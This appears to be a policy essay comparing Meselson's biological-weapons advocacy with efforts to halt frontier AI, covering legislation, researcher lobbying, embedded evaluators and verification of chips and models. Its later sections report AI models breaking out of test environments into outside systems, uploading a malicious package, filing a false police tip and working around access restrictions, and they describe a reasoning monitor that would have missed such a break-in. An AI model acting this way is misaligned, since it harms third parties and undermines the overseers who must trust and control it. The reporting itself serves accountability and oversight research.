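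No law plainly lets a president forbid a private company from training a model. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even in wartime. A president might declare an emergency and try anyway, and companies with government contracts might prefer to comply. But Trump has mostly used his powers against AI regulation. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

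Congress could pass a ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas put forward a bill to ban superintelligence. It is unlikely to become law, because it would need a majority in the House, normally sixty votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. It also lapses in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms could help a new version, but that bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override him.

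The states have moved faster but asked for less, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois don't order anyone to stop. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

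Some campaigners have asked a court to order a halt instead. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to use California's laws on unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). A judge could in principle do so, but it would be an extraordinary use of a consumer protection law, and the companies would certainly appeal.

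The people who run AI companies could order a halt most quickly. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except electing most of the board. A few people could therefore probably halt one of the world's most advanced AI programmes. Their competitors would carry on, which is the usual reason companies give for not stopping.

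None of these people has power over Chinese developers, except through the supply of chips. Beijing could presumably halt its own companies more easily than Washington could halt American ones. But Chinese companies have already published the weights of some models, and nobody can recall the copies. Moonshot, for example, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and a month later the model was the leading open-weight one on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

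An American halt to AI work wouldn't stop other countries, but Nixon couldn't stop the Soviet programme either, and his decision still counted as a success. The best models come from a few American companies, so Congress and a willing president could halt most frontier work. Nixon could decide alone, though, while they would have to agree with each other and probably win in court.

### What Hinton and Bengio have changed

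Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, both sign many open letters. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Bengio works more through official bodies.

In September 2025, AI researchers backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signers wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. With less than a month left, governments have reached no such agreement. In October 2025, they also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. No government has adopted such a prohibition.

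The Sanders–Casar bill is the clearest sign that the October statement had some effect, since it makes the same demand less than a year later. Hinton had also discussed AI's dangers with Sanders before an audience at Georgetown University in November 2025. That is reasonable evidence that he influenced one senator, which is far short of influencing the Senate.

On 13 October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined more than 400 scientists in a more modest request, for an international body to set standards for containing models and keep a record of failures. Companies would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment that summer and broken into the systems of Hugging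 Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that other developers then disclosed similar incidents.

It is too early to say much about this letter's effect. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international board with incident reporting before the letter came out. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. But according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they set no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed.

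Bengio's official work gives him a more regular audience. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit in 2023, and he has served on the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board. But the report by design makes no policy recommendations, whereas Nixon's science committee advised him on what to do.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The UN post may have helped prompt his appeal. He cannot make any country act on it, however, and his term ends on 31 December.

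Bengio and Hinton have had mixed results lobbying legislators. Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety since. In 2024 he and Hinton endorsed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed a lighter law on transparency a year later. That law is probably the most concrete result their advocacy has helped produce, though many other people worked on it.

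### Company staff and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a much less famous researcher, got a quicker response from Washington. Coxon, who worked at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, wrote on X that Coxon was correct and added, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

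According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Congress reacted more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies. Most of the lawmakers who called for new rules were Democrats, but some Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

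Crediting Coxon with that bill overstates his influence. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while." Lawmakers also had other reasons to worry, because several AI models had by then broken into outside systems during tests. Coxon's warning seems to have led more lawmakers to speak up, much as the dead sheep in Utah had made congressmen interested in nerve gas.

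Part of Meselson's advantage was that he had worked inside the government. Hinton can say that AI companies are building something dangerous, but he has not worked at one since 2023. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI see models that the public doesn't. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many of them no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that some think training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back.

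A few outsiders now have similar access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the same access as employees. The company compares them to bank examiners stationed inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), these groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

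These evaluators are the closest AI equivalent to Meselson when he had clearance at Fort Detrick, and they have the advantage that they can publish, while his first report went into a file. But they get their access from companies, not from the government that would make the decision, as Meselson did, so they still have to find a way to reach anyone in government who can act on what they learn.

### How much access matters

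Hinton and Bengio reach a far larger public than Meselson ever did. Millions have heard Hinton's warnings, while few people outside biology knew Meselson's name in 1969. Hinton and Bengio are also well connected abroad. In July 2025, Hinton went to Shanghai and joined Chinese scientists in a statement on keeping AI under human control, similar to Meselson's work at Pugwash.

They see much less of what they want to stop. Meselson could win the toxin decision with an argument that any newspaper reader could have made because, by 1970, the people arguing about toxins broadly agreed on what the weapons could do. DuBridge and Meselson disagreed only about whether to keep an option open. AI experts, however, disagree about whether the danger exists at all. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. An official who hears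 from both sides needs evidence, and much of the best evidence is inside the companies.

Meselson doubted that most people could follow his advice to go to the top. Without Kissinger, he thought he might have persuaded Bundy, since they were on joking terms. But Bundy had already had an opportunity to act in the 1960s, and he was busy. Having a friend in the White House helped Meselson only once the White House had its own reasons to want an answer.

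Neither Hinton nor Bengio is known to have a friend that close to Trump. The AI researchers who can most easily meet somebody powerful work for the AI companies, but each executive they can reach has the power to halt only one company.

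## Whether violations can be traced to their source

A scientist who wins a ban must then worry about whether anybody will keep it. One way to find out is verification, which means routine checks such as inspections of vaccine factories. Attribution starts after something has gone wrong, when investigators try to establish the cause and who was responsible.

Nixon gave up the American biological weapons without asking other countries for anything in return, so he had no agreement to verify, and there had been no germ attack to trace. Governments then agreed on the BWC without providing for inspections. The ability to trace violations therefore does little to explain Meselson's success in 1969, and AI researchers could in principle win a ban that nobody knew how to police, though it might not last.

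### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and soon broke it. Its government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that worked on biological weapons. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

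*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the BWC with four other security agreements and points out that defectors, not the treaty, exposed the Soviet programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the treaty was signed.

Western governments had nearly caught the Soviet Union ten years earlier. In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow.

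### Sverdlovsk

News of the outbreak reached the Western press in early 1980. Soviet journals then reported that people had caught anthrax by eating infected meat or handling infected animals. American agencies believed that the victims had inhaled spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. The Soviet story was believable because the region's livestock had suffered from anthrax since before the 1917 revolution.

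A CIA analyst asked Meselson for advice. Meselson told Digital Watch that he calculated that much less than a gram of spores could have killed people miles downwind. A Soviet veterinary journal named the villages where animals had died, and he noticed that they lay in a straight line, as if the wind had carried something over them. But the main highway ran the same way, and people selling bad meat could have driven along it. He decided that someone had to go there and investigate.

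Meselson began asking for permission in 1983. A Soviet official encouraged him, then withdrew support after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that September. Meselson eventually got as far as Moscow, and in 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States to give their account. They said that 79 of the 96 patients had intestinal anthrax, and that all 64 deaths were among those 79.

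Meselson called this story "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks," according to the New York Times profile *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity* (Wade, 1994). In his 2025 recollections, he sounds more suspicious of the Soviets than he was in 1988.

In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted the military was to blame. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. He gave no details, and the head of his disarmament committee doubted the claim. The next month Meselson and his team finally spent two weeks in the city.

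The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still had organs and tissue from 42 of the victims. All 42 had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, and only nine had it in those around the gut. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, called these findings "strongly indicative of inhalation anthrax." They made tainted meat a very unlikely cause, though they didn't show where the spores had come from.

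To trace the anthrax spores to their source, the team needed to know where people had been when they inhaled them. The Russian government had a list of 68 people who had died, compiled from KGB records so that it could compensate their families. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist married to Meselson, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of them, and with nine survivors or their relatives. The interviewers asked where each person had worked and spent time before falling ill.

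In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped 66 patients whose homes and workplaces they knew. They placed daytime workers at their workplaces and placed night workers, pensioners and people on holiday at their homes. Fifty-seven of the 66 fell in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked outside it.

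Five patients who seemed not to fit, because they lived and worked elsewhere, were among the most useful for dating the release. Their families explained that the men had been attending army reserve classes at a base just south of Compound 19. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. Since the first known patient fell ill on 4 April, the release almost certainly happened in the daytime at the start of that week.

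Sheep and cattle had also died in six villages farther along the same line. The farthest was Abramovo, 50 km from Compound 19, where the first two sheep died on 5 April.

Wind records settled the date. The city's airport had reported the wind direction every three hours, and an American research centre in Colorado had kept the data. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. It hardly ever blew that way during the rest of the month. Meselson gave the date as 4 April in the Digital Watch interview, but he was speaking from memory.

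It is hard to think of another explanation that fits all this evidence. Bad meat would not explain why illness depended on whether people worked downwind of a germ laboratory on one particular Monday.

Meselson and colleagues traced the anthrax to a military compound, but they didn't show that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. They estimated that Compound 19 had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, while American intelligence had suspected about 10 kilograms. Officials at the facility said they had been working on a vaccine, and the convention allows defensive research. Wade, however, asked why the Soviets would have lied so elaborately about an accident in legal research.

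Proving that the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a Soviet military facility took fifteen years and required permission to visit the city. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the time the proof was published, so it could no longer be held responsible.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with weapons made from fungal toxins. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft dropping a sticky yellow substance that made people ill. The US government put the number of dead at more than ten thousand, and Haig said samples from the region contained high levels of three toxins.

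Meselson told Digital Watch that he first suspected an old French riot gas. He got some of the yellow material from a friend on an Army collecting team and passed a speck to an electron microscopist at the Smithsonian Institution, who found pollen from many kinds of Southeast Asian trees. He then called a meeting of experts, whose best idea was that the poison had made bees vomit. Somebody then telephoned Tom Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, who said the spots were bee droppings. The next day Meselson found similar spots on cars near his home in Massachusetts.

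The journalist Seymour Hersh raised a good objection. Bees in cold countries defecate in showers in spring because they have spent the winter shut in their nests, but Laos has no winter. So Meselson went to Thailand, where a huge number of bees flew over his team and showered it with feces.

The pollen supported Meselson's explanation that the spots were bee droppings. The grains had lost the protein inside them, as they do when a bee digests them, and different spots on a single leaf contained different mixtures of pollen. British, French and Swedish government laboratories also found pollen in their samples, but no toxins. American teams that investigated in the region between 1983 and 1985 found nothing to support Haig's accusation, and the US government kept their reports from the public until The New York Times wrote about them in 1987.

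American officials suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to help people inhale the toxin. Meselson thought it far-fetched that anyone would make a weapon by collecting pollen that bees had already digested.

Most scientists who have reviewed the evidence now think the accusation was wrong, but the United States has never withdrawn it, and many of its documents are still secret. A 2007 review in the journal *Politics and the Life Sciences* concluded that somebody had probably used a chemical or biological weapon in the region, though it could not identify the weapon or who used it. Bee droppings explain the yellow spots very well, but something else could still have made some of the refugees ill.

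American intelligence was right about Sverdlovsk, while Meselson leaned toward the wrong explanation until he went there. He was probably right, however, that American intelligence had misjudged yellow rain. Outsiders could correct both mistakes because much of the evidence was physical, and no government had managed to hide all of it.

### Watching chips and data centres

The United States could leave the BWC unverified because its nuclear weapons protected it if the Soviets cheated. A country that stopped building frontier AI would have no such protection against a rival that carried on in secret, so governments would probably insist on verification before agreeing to stop. AI researchers may therefore have to work out how to verify a ban before they can win one, while Meselson could leave that problem until afterwards.

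AI development is easier to monitor than germ warfare in one respect. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, whereas anthrax grows from a few spores in equipment that could also make vaccines.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, chips could help verify their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the reply time limits how far away a chip can be. Both methods depend on knowing where the chips went originally, but American prosecutors have already charged several people with smuggling Nvidia's chips to China.

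It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a register of its work, so that inspectors could check whether enough time was left over for a secret run. To test the register, inspectors could repeat some of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted, but no such place exists yet. Measuring electricity use alone probably wouldn't catch a government that was trying to cheat.

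A more promising idea is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, say, could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for a finished model to answer questions, but not for the group to join many others in training a new one. Without such limits, a cheat could spread one training run across many modest sites, and inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Better algorithms add to the difficulty by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

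Copies of a finished model are even harder to monitor. The main hope is to keep the weights from leaving a guarded data centre, but it is already too late to do that for open-weight models.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even very soon, if they had the political will and let inspectors in. But most of the methods they describe need years of research first. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI work, so they have some motive to be optimistic about verification.

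### Tracing what a model has done

When an AI model causes harm while running on its developer's computers, the developer usually has a transcript of what the model wrote and did, whereas investigators at Sverdlovsk had no comparable record.

Anthropic found its most serious known incidents this way. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Two of the three hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

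The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some it should have included. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR's planned investigation, and they showed a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. So the records were good enough to identify the culprit, but the first search didn't find every break-in.

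The cause of the break-ins was harder to establish than the events themselves. In July Anthropic attributed them mainly to an operational failure, because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. By September the company had decided that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, despite plenty of evidence that the targets were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed it. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed this case because it accepted Claude's reasoning.

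Claude had not tried to hide its tracks in any of the four incidents. A model that did would be harder to investigate.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October. It described less serious cases, such as Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic told the agencies and the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request.

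The Philadelphia police identified themselves as the recipients of a false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. On 18 July the model, which was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form on the department's site for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. According to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip and told the police on 7 October.

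The tip did little harm, but the police had it in their files for almost twelve weeks without knowing that an AI had sent it. They found out only because Anthropic looked and then told them. The KGB took the hospital records at Sverdlovsk, but Meselson's team could still work from graves, tissue and wind data. An outsider investigating an AI company that deleted its transcripts would probably have much less evidence.

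The incident reports that scientists called for in October, and evaluators stationed inside companies, would make outsiders less dependent on a company's goodwill. Neither would help much when a model runs on machines the company doesn't control. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company found and stopped people who were using Claude for cyberattacks, fraud and other purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. It could do this because they were using its service. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves, only they have the logs, if any exist.

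### Fear of being caught

Meselson thinks the main purpose of inspection is to give people "an incentive to not do anything wrong in the first place." He told Digital Watch that an official planning a secret programme has to consider that an inspector might notice something, or that an employee might talk to the inspector privately. A Soviet diplomat had told him that when a committee met to share out money for weapons, somebody from the foreign ministry could ask what would happen if they got caught, since the diplomats would have to deal with the scandal.

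This theory is sensible but hard to test, because nobody can count the violations that officials decided against. The cases that Wasil and colleagues collected are mixed. Syria used chemical weapons even though the CWC provides for inspections. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and international inspectors later confirmed the violation.

Meselson expects the fear to be strongest in business, where "the public relations consequences can be annihilating." Recent experience gives that only weak support. Anthropic admitted to four break-ins in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue still rose. But Anthropic was admitting to accidents, and customers might be less forgiving of a company caught secretly breaking a ban.

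How much a company would gain by cheating probably matters more than whether the violation could be traced to it. A drug company that made anthrax would risk its whole business for something it could never openly sell. An AI company that secretly trained a banned model might expect to own the most valuable product in the world, and its executives could decide that this was worth a scandal.

Violators might have more reason to fear their own staff. A large secret training run would need many engineers, and employees at the leading American companies have already criticised their employers in public. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well for checking many kinds of agreement, and neither requires new technology. They would work less well in a country where employees had to escape abroad before talking, as Pasechnik did.
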